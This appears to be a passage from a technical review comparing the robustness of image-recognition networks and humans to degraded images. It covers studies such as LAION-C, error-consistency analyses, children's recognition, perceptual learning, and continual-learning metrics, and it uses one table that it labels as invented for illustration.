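The effect of architecture is less certain than the table suggests. ViT-L did much better than any standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, but ViT-S did slightly worse than ResNet-152 (58.4%). In a regression across all 52 models, large training sets were clearly associated with higher accuracy, while transformers had no significant advantage of their own (p = 0.86). The size of the data effect depended on the architecture (p = 0.02). The paper's main text describes the effects of architecture and data as additive, which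 the regression does not support.

Adversarial training did not help with random degradations. It trains a network on images that contain the small changes most likely to cause a wrong answer, and a setting called $\epsilon$ limits the size of those changes. The benchmark includes five ResNet-50s with $\epsilon$ from 0 to 5. Random degradations disrupted the networks trained with a larger $\epsilon$ more easily, and rotating the photograph by 90 degrees lowered accuracy by 50%. Average accuracy across the 17 sets fell less, from 54.5% at $\epsilon = 0$ to 50.1% at $\epsilon = 5$, with almost no change up to $\epsilon = 1$. Adversarial training also steadily increased shape bias, so this is another case in which a stronger shape bias did not bring general robustness.

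OpenAI's CLIP was trained on images and captions from the web to match each image with its caption. Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out which part of CLIP explained its results. They used CLIP to relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it was no more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50. A version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer also did poorly on most of the test sets. Neither better labels nor caption training alone can therefore explain CLIP's results, and the training method seems to work well only with a transformer.

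### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different photographs. Error consistency measures how far they succeed and fail on the same ones, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. If $p_o$ is the fraction of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

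Here $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if their errors are unrelated. Suppose both observers classify 95% of images correctly. By chance they would both be right on $0.95 \times 0.95 = 90.25\%$ of images and both wrong on $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$, so they would agree on 90.5%. If they in fact agree on 93%, the error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.93 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.26$$

Agreement on 93% of images sounds high, but it is only about a quarter of the way from chance to complete agreement.

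The benchmark computes $\kappa$ separately at each level of each manipulation and then averages the values. Pooling the levels would inflate the score, because any two observers tend to succeed on mild degradations and fail on severe ones.

Two observers with different accuracies can't reach a $\kappa$ of 1, because the more accurate one must be right on some images that the other gets wrong. With accuracies of 70% and 83%, for example, they can agree on at most 87% of images, and the highest possible $\kappa$ is about 0.65. This limit matters for networks that are much more accurate than people, but it is far too high to explain their scores.

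| Network | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.165 |
| Noisy Student | 0.169 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.208 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 0.211 |
| ViT-L, 14 million images | 0.206 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 0.240 |
| CLIP | 0.281 |

Noisy Student had nearly twice AlexNet's accuracy but about the same error consistency with people. Training ResNet-50 on 940 million images raised its accuracy by 12 points but barely raised its error consistency. Adversarial training made ResNet-50 less accurate but made its errors more like people's. CLIP had the highest error consistency with people, though people still agreed with one another much more than with any network.

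These averages combine two groups of image sets with different results. On the five sets where people did better than the networks, more accurate networks also made more human-like errors, and on sketches, CLIP and the largest SWSL network agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with each other. On the 12 sets where the best networks had overtaken people, more robust networks did not make more human-like errors. Most of the degradations in this report are in the second group.

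Networks agreed with one another far more than with people, and their agreement depended more on training data than on design. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were both trained on ImageNet, had an error consistency of 0.68. Two ResNet-50s had an error consistency of only 0.10 when one was trained on Stylized-ImageNet instead. On silhouettes, the two pairs had similar error consistency (0.71 and 0.67). Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in that dataset but not in general.

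### LAION-C

Higher accuracy on noise or low contrast is hard to interpret for a network trained on hundreds of millions of web images, because some of those images are noisy or low in contrast. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that most of ImageNet-C's degradations are no longer out-of-distribution for such networks. They made a new test from six artificial degradations that they expected to be rare even on the web:

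- Mosaic divides the image into tiles and replaces each with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares of a grid lighter and darker.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with squares, circles and stars.
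- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.

Each degradation has five levels. The dataset contains 131,040 images in sixteen categories, some of which differ from the 2018 categories. Li and colleagues evaluated 58 vision models.

They also tested 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in 2018 and 2021, followed by two seconds to click on a category. This gave people time to look around the image, so brief viewing cannot explain any lead the networks had. Each person also saw 300 images with the same degradation, enough to get used to it, while the networks' weights stayed fixed.

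The table compares accuracy averaged over the five levels. For each degradation, the best model is the one that scored highest among the 18 with published results for individual degradations.

| | ResNet-50 | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
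| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. This is clearly true of the last three degradations. The best models and the best observers were about equal on glitched images and vertical lines, but the best person was 4.4 points ahead on mosaics. People also beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

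Each person saw only two of the six degradations, so the "best person" in each row is the highest scorer among about six people and may differ between rows. With 300 trials per person, each score has a standard error of close to 3 points, and choosing the highest score favors people who were lucky. The human lead on mosaics is therefore uncertain. The best model also varies between rows, but one vision transformer, EVA02-L, beat the average person on all six degradations, so that result does not depend on combining several networks.

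The size of the human lead depends on the network. ViT-B with 32-pixel patches, a vision transformer trained on two billion web images, averaged 36.4% over the six degradations, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 19.9% for ResNet-50. The human lead over the older convolutional networks was as large on these new degradations as on many of the old ones.

The error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 (a figure caption in the same paper gives 0.15 to 0.45). Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the models succeed by using different features from people. The range is similar to that of 2021, but it has no human baseline because each person saw a different set of images. With only one human answer per image, the study cannot show how well two people would agree.

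Scores were as low as 7%, so some of the degradations may remove the information needed to recognize the object. To check this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the six degradations applied.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
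| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Clean images | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Most of the images contain enough information to be classified, including many that people got wrong. Even on the strongest mosaics, accuracy rose from 14.7% to 47.7%. The figures for shapes and stickers are less reliable, because the paper's results for each level do not average to these totals.

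Fine-tuning specialized ViT-H for all six degradations at once, much as ResNet-50 had learned eight kinds of image in 2018, and lowered its accuracy on clean images by only 0.6 points. Li and colleagues did not test the network on a seventh degradation, and they advise against training on LAION-C except for analysis.

### Better generalisation or earlier exposure

A network may do well on a degradation because it generalises better than older networks, or because its training images included similar degradations. Li and colleagues used three tests to check whether LAION-C's images are less similar than ImageNet-C's to the training images in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images.

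They first searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's degradations and related terms, and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and pixelated pictures. To compare difficulty, they then tested the models on LAION-C and on a version of ImageNet-C with the same sixteen categories. The models' scores had levelled off near the top on ImageNet-C, but were lower and much more spread out on LAION-C.

The third test used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images through a network's internal responses to them. If the responses have averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance is

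$$d = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The distance is 0 when the averages and covariances are the same. Calculated from the responses of a CLIP-trained transformer, the distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

All three results agree, but none shows that the new degradations are absent from web data. Difficulty is a poor measure of novelty, since a sticker over an object makes it harder to recognise even when stickers are familiar. The Fréchet distance compares whole collections, so a few thousand mosaics among two billion images would hardly change it. Yet a few examples may be enough for a network, as Mintun and colleagues found for impulse noise. The glitch effect is also modelled on a public program for making such images, so some of its output may well be on the web.

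The evidence of overlap is better for image styles. Li and colleagues cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, including *Does CLIP's generalization performance mainly stem from high train-test similarity?* (2023), as showing that LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images, overlaps with test sets defined by style. Overlap alone does not show whether similarity is the main reason CLIP generalizes, because a network might do just as well without the overlapping images. Findings about sketches and paintings also may not apply to noise and blur.

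Exposure alone does not easily explain the 2021 results. Blurred photographs are common on the web and eidolon images are not, so exposure should have helped more with blur. But the best networks did better than people on all three eidolon tests and worse on blur. Geirhos and colleagues thought it unlikely that CLIP was trained on many eidolon images, though its training data probably included more greyscale and low-contrast ones. The comparison is imperfect because people have a lifetime of experience with blur, which makes human performance harder to match.

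A training method can also provide something close to exposure. Masked image modelling hides patches of a photograph and trains the network to fill them in. The four networks in the LAION-C study trained this way scored between 34.6% and 53.4% on stickers, while none of the other twelve vision networks in the table of results exceeded 24.6%. Two of the four, both called BEiT, scored below 12% on geometric shapes. Practice with hidden patches seems to help when stickers cover the object, but not with every kind of covering.

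Some of the gains may come from using the background rather than recognising the object. At the strongest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think the models then rely on what surrounds it. For instance, water around the edge of an image makes "boat" a good guess. Using what remains of an image is a real ability, but relying on water would fail for a boat on a trailer.

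Earlier exposure probably accounts for part of the high scores on ImageNet-C, but that benchmark was made for networks trained on ImageNet and cannot measure how large the part is. Earlier exposure is a weaker explanation for results on eidolon images and the luminance checkerboard, on which one network reached 98.6%. The best recent networks therefore seem to generalise better than those of 2018, though how much better remains uncertain without a full account of what their training images contain.

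### Error patterns in the 2026 reanalyses

Several studies published in 2026 reused the human responses from 2018 and 2021 to compare errors more closely. Because the studies share these data, their agreement is weaker evidence than new experiments would provide.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, object to averaging over levels that differ greatly in difficulty. They put the 2021 manipulations on a single scale according to how much each level lowers human accuracy. If $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_u$ are people's average accuracies on degraded and undegraded images, after conversion to log-odds, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation on undegraded images, the score is

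$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_d - \bar{l}_u}{s_u}$$

A more negative score means a harder condition. The scores fell into four groups, which correspond roughly to undegraded, moderately hard, very hard and unrecognisable images. Xu and colleagues left out the last group because people were guessing on those images, so their errors had no pattern for a network to match.

They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. The measure of agreement combined error consistency with how often two observers chose the same wrong category when both were wrong.

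On moderately hard images, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were often more accurate. On very hard images, the transformers' errors were more human-like, and the error consistency of convolutional networks was close to zero under blur and uniform noise. Models trained on images with text, such as CLIP, did well at both levels of difficulty. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

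A single average over all levels can therefore make either design look better, depending on how many hard conditions it includes. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the models also differ in their training, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also group EfficientNet, a convolutional network, with the transformers.

In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) looked at the direction of errors. If people call 6% of cats dogs and 4% of dogs cats, the pair is slightly asymmetric, with a difference of 0.02. If a network calls 40% of cats bottles and no bottles cats, the difference is 0.40. Sixteen categories make 120 pairs. Breadth is the share of pairs with any such difference, and strength is the average size of the difference among those pairs.

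| | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks in the 2018 data | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| Specialists | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on a mixture of degradations | 0.583 | 0.025 |

People had weak preferences spread over many pairs, while networks had fewer and stronger ones. This result quantifies the 2018 networks' tendency to keep answering "bottle" or "dog". The favoured category changed with the degradation, and errors above the chance level went to about five categories on average (six for people), so the networks did not have just one default answer.

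Training on degraded images removed the strong preferences but did not produce the human pattern. Specialists and networks trained on mixtures had preferences as weak as people's or weaker, but over fewer pairs. Their overall asymmetry was close to the human level, so they would have looked human-like on that measure alone.

The difference in strength is more reliable than the difference in breadth. Breadth counts even tiny differences, so it grows with the number of answers in the data, and single observers had lower breadth than the group. The difference in strength held for every observer, with values between 0.024 and 0.043 for individuals and between 0.121 and 0.154 for the standard networks and the networks trained on degraded images, excluding the specialists and mixtures in the table.

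Caglar and colleagues found the same contrast in 15 newer models from the 2021 benchmark. A group that included CLIP, BiT-M and ViT-L, all near the top for error consistency, had a breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people. (Both figures combine all levels of a degradation, which raises the human value above the one in the table.) So a model can fail on somewhat more of the same photographs as people and still give very different wrong answers.

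In *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026), Caglar, Mediano and Lin also compared how gradually people and 18 models lose information as they make more serious errors. They estimated a penalty for each confusion from an observer's own answers, then calculated the least information needed to keep the average penalty below a given level. The resulting curve was smoother for people than for most networks. CLIP's curve changed more abruptly than the human one, although its accuracy was not significantly different.

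Vision transformers were the exception, with curves about as smooth as people's. But they were also among the models with the lowest breadth, and their errors on moderately hard images were the least human-like in Xu's analysis. These measures therefore don't give a single ranking of designs by similarity to people.

### Multimodal models

Multimodal models take both images and text as input. Li and colleagues tested two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 48,000 LAION-C images. The prompt briefly described each of the sixteen categories and asked the model to choose one. GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%, both above the average person's 47.0% but well below the best vision network's 67.5%. When GPT-4o was wrong about an image with stickers, it had typically named something shown on the stickers. Newer models have since replaced both, so these scores don't indicate how well current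 ones would do.

*DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tests 18 more recent multimodal models on a different skill. The models name the degradation in an image and judge its severity, without having to say what the image shows. The test applies 27 degradations at five levels to 100 photographs, which makes 13,500 questions with four possible answers each. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, got 61.9% right and GPT-5.4 got 51.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

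Three people with experience in imaging answered 256 of the questions. Individually, they averaged 60.2%, and their majority vote scored 65.7%, each with a margin of error of about six points. The best model was therefore about as accurate as one of these people.

Of the three wrong answers, one gives the right degradation at the wrong level, one gives the wrong degradation at the right level, and one is wrong about both. A model that always identified the degradation but guessed the level would therefore score 50%, close to GPT-5.4's result. GPT-5.4 scored 38.4% on the mildest level and 72.9% on the strongest.

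Recognising an object despite a distortion requires almost the opposite skill to identifying the distortion. A network that recognises a dog through noise may do so by discarding the noise early on, which leaves little information about the type of noise. Another model could correctly report strong Gaussian blur but fail to recognise the blurred object. GPT-5.4's 51.6% on *DistortBench* therefore cannot be compared with GPT-4o's 54.1% on LAION-C.

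## What people learn from experience with degraded images

Dodge and Karam objected to the early comparisons with networks because people may recognise degraded objects well simply from years of practice. If robustness takes years to build up, young children should have much less of it than adults. If practice improves it, adults should get better at recognising noisy objects after training on them. Neither result would show that experience with one degradation helps people with a new one. Geirhos and colleagues wanted networks to have that ability, but it is the one with the least evidence in people.

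### Children and degraded photographs

In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults, collecting 23,474 trials. Of the children, 48 saw photographs with salt-and-pepper noise on 0, 10, 20 or 35% of the pixels, and 46 saw eidolon images with full coherence and a reach of 0, 4, 8 or 16. The other 52 saw pictures whose shape and texture belonged to different categories.

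The children did an easier version of the 2018 task. Each photograph stayed on screen for 300 milliseconds instead of 200, and the child answered by pointing to an icon on a laminated sheet, with no time limit. Children played as a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide and earned stars for correct answers. The experimenter explained the noise by telling them that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on the pictures. The children could stop after any block of 20 trials.

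The youngest children usually stopped early. A preprint of the study, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), lists 1,240 noise trials from fifteen children aged 4 to 6, or about 83 each out of a possible 320. Each noise level therefore had 310 trials, with a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points. Children who kept going contributed more trials to these averages, and they may have found the task easy. The adult baseline comes from only three people per experiment.

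Accuracy rose with age, and the largest step was between the 4–6 and 7–9 age groups. The youngest children were clearly less accurate than adults even on undegraded photographs, so Huber and colleagues also divided each group's accuracy $A$ at degradation level $s$ by its accuracy at level 0:

$$R(s) = \frac{A(s)}{A(0)}$$

On this measure, 4- to 6-year-olds were about as robust as adults to salt-and-pepper noise and very nearly as robust to eidolon distortion.

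The ratio is useful if young children mainly lack certain categories. If a child doesn't know a quarter of them but recognises the rest as well as an adult does, the child's accuracy would be roughly three quarters of the adult's at every noise level, and the child's ratio would be the same as the adult's. The results for single categories fit this fairly well. Without degradation, the youngest children recognised 36% of clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but they were almost as good as adults at recognising airplanes. Huber and colleagues concluded that children add categories as they grow and do not change how they recognise objects.

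The ratio can also make a poor observer look good. Someone who guesses at random scores a perfect 1, because noise cannot make guessing any worse. Huber and colleagues point this out and use plain accuracy for their main comparison with networks.

In that comparison, VGG-19 and ResNeXt, two convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet, were 15% to 30% less robust than the youngest children. Three networks trained on more images did much better, sometimes beating adults. To avoid frustrating the children, the researchers used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which probably widened the human lead a little.

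Children also made many of the same mistakes as adults. On images with salt-and-pepper noise, the average error consistency between people from different age groups was 0.36, compared with 0.13 between people and networks. The values for individual pairs are rough, because a pair needed to share only 20 images to be included, but the averages are far apart. When shape and texture conflicted, the youngest children chose by shape 88% of the time and adults 97%, while none of the five networks did so more than 57% of the time.

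Some kinds of recognition mature later. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* describes children aged 4 and 5 looking for parts of objects in two-tone (black and white) images. They often succeeded when a part had a clear outline, but made large errors when its boundary was broken or hidden. Asked to find a hat, many picked a hat-shaped outline somewhere else in the picture. This task depends on using prior knowledge to organise an ambiguous image, so the results do not contradict those for noise. But they show that children can be robust to noise and eidolon distortion at age five without matching adults on every hard image.

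### How many images a child has seen

A five-year-old has been looking at things for five years, and early robustness would be less surprising if that amounted to as many images as the largest networks train on. Huber and colleagues estimated the number from fixations, the short pauses between eye movements in which people take in most visual information. Their estimate amounts to

$$N = \frac{T\,r}{k}$$

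where $T$ is the number of seconds a person has been awake since birth, $r$ is the number of fixations per second and $k$ is how many fixations count as one new image.

They took $T$ from published sleep data, which gave 99.4 million seconds for the youngest group, whose average age was 5.1. This looks slightly high, at almost 15 hours awake per day from birth, but the choice of $k$ matters far more. They took $r$ from a study of children inspecting pictures, in which fixations at that age lasted about 390 milliseconds each, or 2.56 fixations per second. The task had no adult data, so they extended the children's trend linearly to age 28.

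The largest estimate counts every fixation as a new image, which gives $99.4 \times 2.56 \approx 254$ million for a five-year-old. But a child who looks at a bowl of cereal for a minute hardly sees 150 different images, so the other estimates divide the number of fixations by 3, 24 or 60. The preprint's table gives the results in millions.

| Age group | Every fixation | About one image a second | About one every eight seconds | Lowest estimate |
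|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | 254 | 85 | 10.6 | 4.2 |
| 7–9 | 405 | 135 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| 10–12 | 571 | 190 | 23.8 | 9.5 |
| 13–15 | 779 | 259 | 32.4 | 13.0 |
| Adults | 2,024 | 675 | 84.3 | 33.7 |

Huber and colleagues describe the lowest estimate as one image a minute, but dividing the number of fixations by 60 gives about one every 23 seconds for the youngest group. At one image a minute, a child would see 1.7 million images by age five, not much more than ImageNet contains.

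There are also two ways to count a network's images, by the number of different images in its training set or by the total number of presentations, including repeats.

| Network | Different images | Presentations |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.28 million | 95 million |
| ResNeXt | 1.28 million | 115 million |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion |

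SWAG and the 13- to 15-year-olds had almost the same average accuracy on the more strongly degraded images, about 65%. SWAG needed 7.2 billion image presentations to reach that accuracy. Even if every fixation counts as a new image, the teenagers had seen only about a ninth as many.

BiT-M was about as robust as a child of six or seven, and its 14 million different images are close to the estimate for that age at one image every eight seconds. (The paper says the match holds at one image per second, but the numbers do not support that.) If repeated presentations are counted, BiT-M again needed far more images than the child. Counting repeats seems fairer, because toddlers also see the same few objects over and over.

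The comparison between age groups depends less on these assumptions. From the youngest group to the adults, the estimated number of images grows eightfold for any fixed $k$, while relative robustness hardly changes. So robustness to these two degradations does not keep growing with the amount a person has seen. Experience could still matter a lot in the first four years and have little effect after that. Huber and colleagues did not test younger children because that would have required a different procedure, and they admit that four is already quite old for this kind of question. So their results cannot separate what people are born with from what they learn as infants and toddlers.

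The estimate is also a poor guide to experience with degradation, because it counts a newborn's blurred view the same as a five-year-old's sharp one. Nobody knows what share of a child's fixations fall on things seen through rain, at dusk or out of focus. Some of the children's advantage over ImageNet networks may come from this mixture of clear and degraded views. Huber and colleagues suggest other causes too, though the study tested none of them. Children see continuous scenes, choose where to look and can touch what they see. Evolution may have given them useful assumptions about how objects behave. Children may also create extra training images by recombining memories in imagination and dreams.

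### Learning the same new objects

Estimates of how many fixations a person makes in a lifetime are so uncertain that directly comparing how people and networks learn seems preferable. Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) did this in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, using undegraded images of objects that were new to both. Software generated these three-dimensional objects by simulating embryonic growth and evolution over generations. Objects descended from the same parent formed a category, and the three categories had the invented names Lauz, Puns and Eulf.

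Participants saw 36 training images for 300 milliseconds each, chose a category for each one and learned whether they were right. Then, without feedback, they classified 51 new images, which showed either familiar objects from new angles or objects they had not seen in training. They did this six times, with the same training images but new test images each time. Six networks pretrained on ImageNet went through the same six rounds, twenty times each.

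The analysis included only seven of the twelve participants, because one had started above chance and four showed no clear learning. The human results therefore come from successful learners and probably overstate how fast people learn this task on average. The researchers did not filter the networks in this way.

Data efficiency here means the gain in test accuracy per training image. If $a^{\text{test}}_i$ is test accuracy after round $i$ and $n$ is the number of training images, it is

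$$D_i = \frac{a^{\text{test}}_i - a^{\text{test}}_{i-1}}{n}$$

Chance accuracy with three categories is 33.3%. After six rounds, people reached 75.4%, which is 42 points above chance. That is a gain of 7 points per round, or about 0.19 points per training image in each round. The networks' data efficiency was similar.

This can be consistent with the finding that children need far less data than networks, because the two studies count different images. The 2024 measure excludes the ImageNet photographs that each network had already trained on and everything the participants had seen before the experiment, while the estimate for children includes everything since birth. The 2024 result shows that a network already trained on ImageNet can learn three new categories from 36 images about as well as a person can. A learner could need a huge amount of data at first and very little afterwards.

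The learning curves did differ in shape. People's accuracy on training and test images rose together. The networks' training accuracy rose faster and further, their test accuracy trailed behind it, and for some networks test accuracy fell again after the fourth or fifth round. The study measures this gap as generalisation lag:

$$\Delta G = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i \in E}\big(a^{\text{train}}_i - a^{\text{test}}_i\big)$$

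Here $E$ is the set of rounds in which training accuracy was clearly above chance and test accuracy had not started to fall. A lag of 0.1 means accuracy averaged 10 percentage points lower on new images than on training images. The accuracies in the table are from the sixth round for people and the best round for the networks.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
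| People | 79.0% | 75.4% | 0.002 |
| AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 | 92.3% | 74.6% | 0.107 to 0.232 |
| Vision transformer, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet | 96.3% | 83.1% | 0.048 to 0.256 |

Huber and colleagues conclude that people form categories that generalise from the start, while networks first learn details of the training images and only later something more general. The curves fit this description, but a small lag does not necessarily mean good generalisation. The three newer networks did better than people on new images but still had a lag, because they did even better on the images they had practised with. Someone who learned the general look of a Puns but forgot every individual picture would have almost no lag.

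The study used one set of objects and one group of training settings for the networks, and other settings might change the size of the lag. It also did not test robustness, since none of the images were degraded. Adding noise only to the test images would show whether the categories that people learn so evenly are also more robust to degradation.

### Practising with noisy objects

In *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, Jang and Tong (2025) trained both people and networks on noisy images. The results from people are direct evidence on whether practice makes people robust.

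In the first experiment, twenty people completed 800 training trials in four sessions of about an hour. They did the task from the 2021 study by Jang and colleagues, in which a photograph slowly emerges from Gaussian noise. Each trial used a new photograph, and people found out after each answer whether they were right.

Before and after training, the researchers measured how much noise each person could tolerate when recognising objects in photographs not used in training. Each photograph was on screen for 200 milliseconds, and the procedure adjusted the noise from trial to trial to find the level at which the person got 57% right. This level rose significantly after training. Because the test photographs were new, the improvement cannot come simply from memorising the training photographs.

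The participants might still have got used to the task, or learned to ignore this kind of noise regardless of the object it covered. A second experiment, with 32 new participants, addressed both possibilities. Half trained on eight animate categories, such as bears, owls and hares, and half on eight inanimate ones, such as jeeps, teapots and couches. Each person did 400 trials over three sessions, and Jang and Tong then tested everyone on all sixteen categories.

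| Training | New animate images | New inanimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Animate objects | improved (16 of 16 people) | no significant change |
| Inanimate objects | no significant change | improved (13 of 16 people) |

People improved only on the objects they had trained on. If they had merely got used to the task or learned to filter out Gaussian noise, they should have improved on untrained objects too. The evidence is stronger for the group trained on animals, where the difference between trained and untrained objects was highly significant. In the other group, the difference was not significant at the usual threshold ($p = 0.099$).

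Biased guessing could have exaggerated the pattern. After hundreds of trials with animals, people may guess "bear" or "owl" more often when they are unsure, which would raise their scores on animals and lower them on teapots. Jang and Tong guarded against this in the networks by restricting their answers to the eight categories of the relevant set, but describe no such correction for people.

Six convolutional networks were trained on the same photographs with varying amounts of noise. In the first experiment, they began far less robust than people and ended about equally robust. But they had more practice, going through the 800 images a hundred times while people saw each image once. In the second experiment, the networks, unlike people, also improved somewhat on the untrained set.

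Jang and Tong suspected that people showed no general improvement because everyday life had already made them generally robust. They therefore first trained the networks on mild noise with all sixteen categories, until the networks were about as robust as untrained people. When these networks were then trained on strong noise with only animate or only inanimate objects, they improved further only on the set they had trained on, as people did.

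Further tests on VGG-19 suggest where the two kinds of learning occur. Training on either set improved performance on both when only the first four of the network's nineteen layers could change, but almost only on the trained set when only layers 13 to 19 could change. The early layers respond to simple local patterns that animals and teapots share, so what they learn about noise can apply to either.

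This is a plausible account of human learning, but the match does not prove it. The researchers chose the amount of mild training to reproduce people's starting level, and a visual system that was robust from birth would also have little room for general improvement. The experiment shows that adults can become more robust with a few hours of practice, but it cannot show that they acquired their original robustness in the same way.

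### Transfer to a degradation never met

Jang and Tong tested their networks on ImageNet-C after training them with Gaussian noise. The networks had become much more robust to impulse, shot and speckle noise, somewhat more robust to pixelation and JPEG compression, hardly more robust to blur, and no more robust to most of the other degradations. The human participants did not take a comparable test. They all practised and were tested with Gaussian noise, so their results show that the learning transfers to new photographs, but not whether it transfers to new degradations.

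The children's study comes closer, because few four-year-olds can have seen photographs with a third of the pixels turned black or white. Yet the children coped with them after one example and a story about spilled pepper, which suggests that human robustness extends beyond familiar images from an early age. But no one recorded what the children had seen before, and falling snow or a badly printed picture may be similar enough to have helped. They could also have improved during the session, since even the youngest saw about sixty degraded images on average. Accuracy on each child's first few noisy pictures would be a cleaner measure, but estimating it well would take many more children.

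A human version of the 2018 network experiment would be more informative. One group would practise on objects in uniform noise and another on the same objects without noise. Both would take a test in salt-and-pepper noise before and after. Adults start out far more robust than the networks did, so the gains would probably be small, and the experiment would need enough people to detect them. If the first group improved more on this test, practice with one noise would have helped with the other. If it improved only on uniform noise, then adults' learning from a few hours of practice would be about as narrow as the specialist networks' learning, and adults' broad robustness would have to have another source.

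## Teaching a network one degradation after another

Geirhos and colleagues proposed lifelong learning as a remedy, but did not train any network on one degradation after another. When they trained C1 and C2 on eight kinds of image, the software chose a kind at random for every photograph. Each batch of 64 photographs therefore contained about eight of each kind, and each change to the weights was based on all of them. Because every degradation remained in the training data throughout, the networks had little opportunity to forget any of them. A system that stays in use for years may instead encounter new conditions one at a time, long after its original training has ended.

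### Measuring forgetting and transfer

A small test of the proposal could use three degradations. A network that already recognises clean photographs trains on blurred ones, then on photographs with uniform noise, then on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise. After each stage, the experimenter tests it on new photographs with each of the three. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

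| | Blur | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sequence | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| After training on blur | 85% | 24% | 16% |
| After training on uniform noise | 65% | 75% | 27% |
| After training on salt-and-pepper noise | 45% | 55% | 80% |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined three scores for tables of this kind. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, which is 60% here. Backward transfer compares the last row with the accuracy that the network had just after training on each task. If $A_{k,j}$ is accuracy on task $j$ after stage $k$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

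$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\big(A_{T,j}-A_{j,j}\big)$$

Accuracy on blur fell from 85% to 45% and accuracy on uniform noise from 75% to 55%, so backward transfer is $(-40-20)/2=-30$ points. A large negative value means catastrophic forgetting.

Forward transfer looks at each task just before the network trains on it and compares its accuracy with a baseline $b_j$:

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\big(A_{j-1,j}-b_j\big)$$

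Relative to the first row, training on blur improved performance on uniform noise by 4 points, and the first two training stages improved performance on salt-and-pepper noise by 12. Forward transfer is the average of these gains, 8 points.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato instead used the accuracy of a network with random weights as the baseline, which would be misleading here. With sixteen categories, such a network scores about 6.25%, so forward transfer would be 19.25 points, mostly because the trained network had already learned about objects from clean photographs. Even 8 points may be too high, since longer training can help by itself. If a comparison network spent the same extra time on clean photographs and reached 22% on uniform noise and 18% on salt-and-pepper noise, only $(2+9)/2=5.5$ points would come from the degradations.

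The forward-transfer score also covers only degradations that the network will train on later. Testing for the confetti problem in the 2018 study requires a fourth column for a degradation that no training stage includes, perhaps eidolon images. The experimenter should try several of the six possible orders, because practice with uniform noise might help with salt-and-pepper noise but not the reverse.

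### Why later training damages earlier skills

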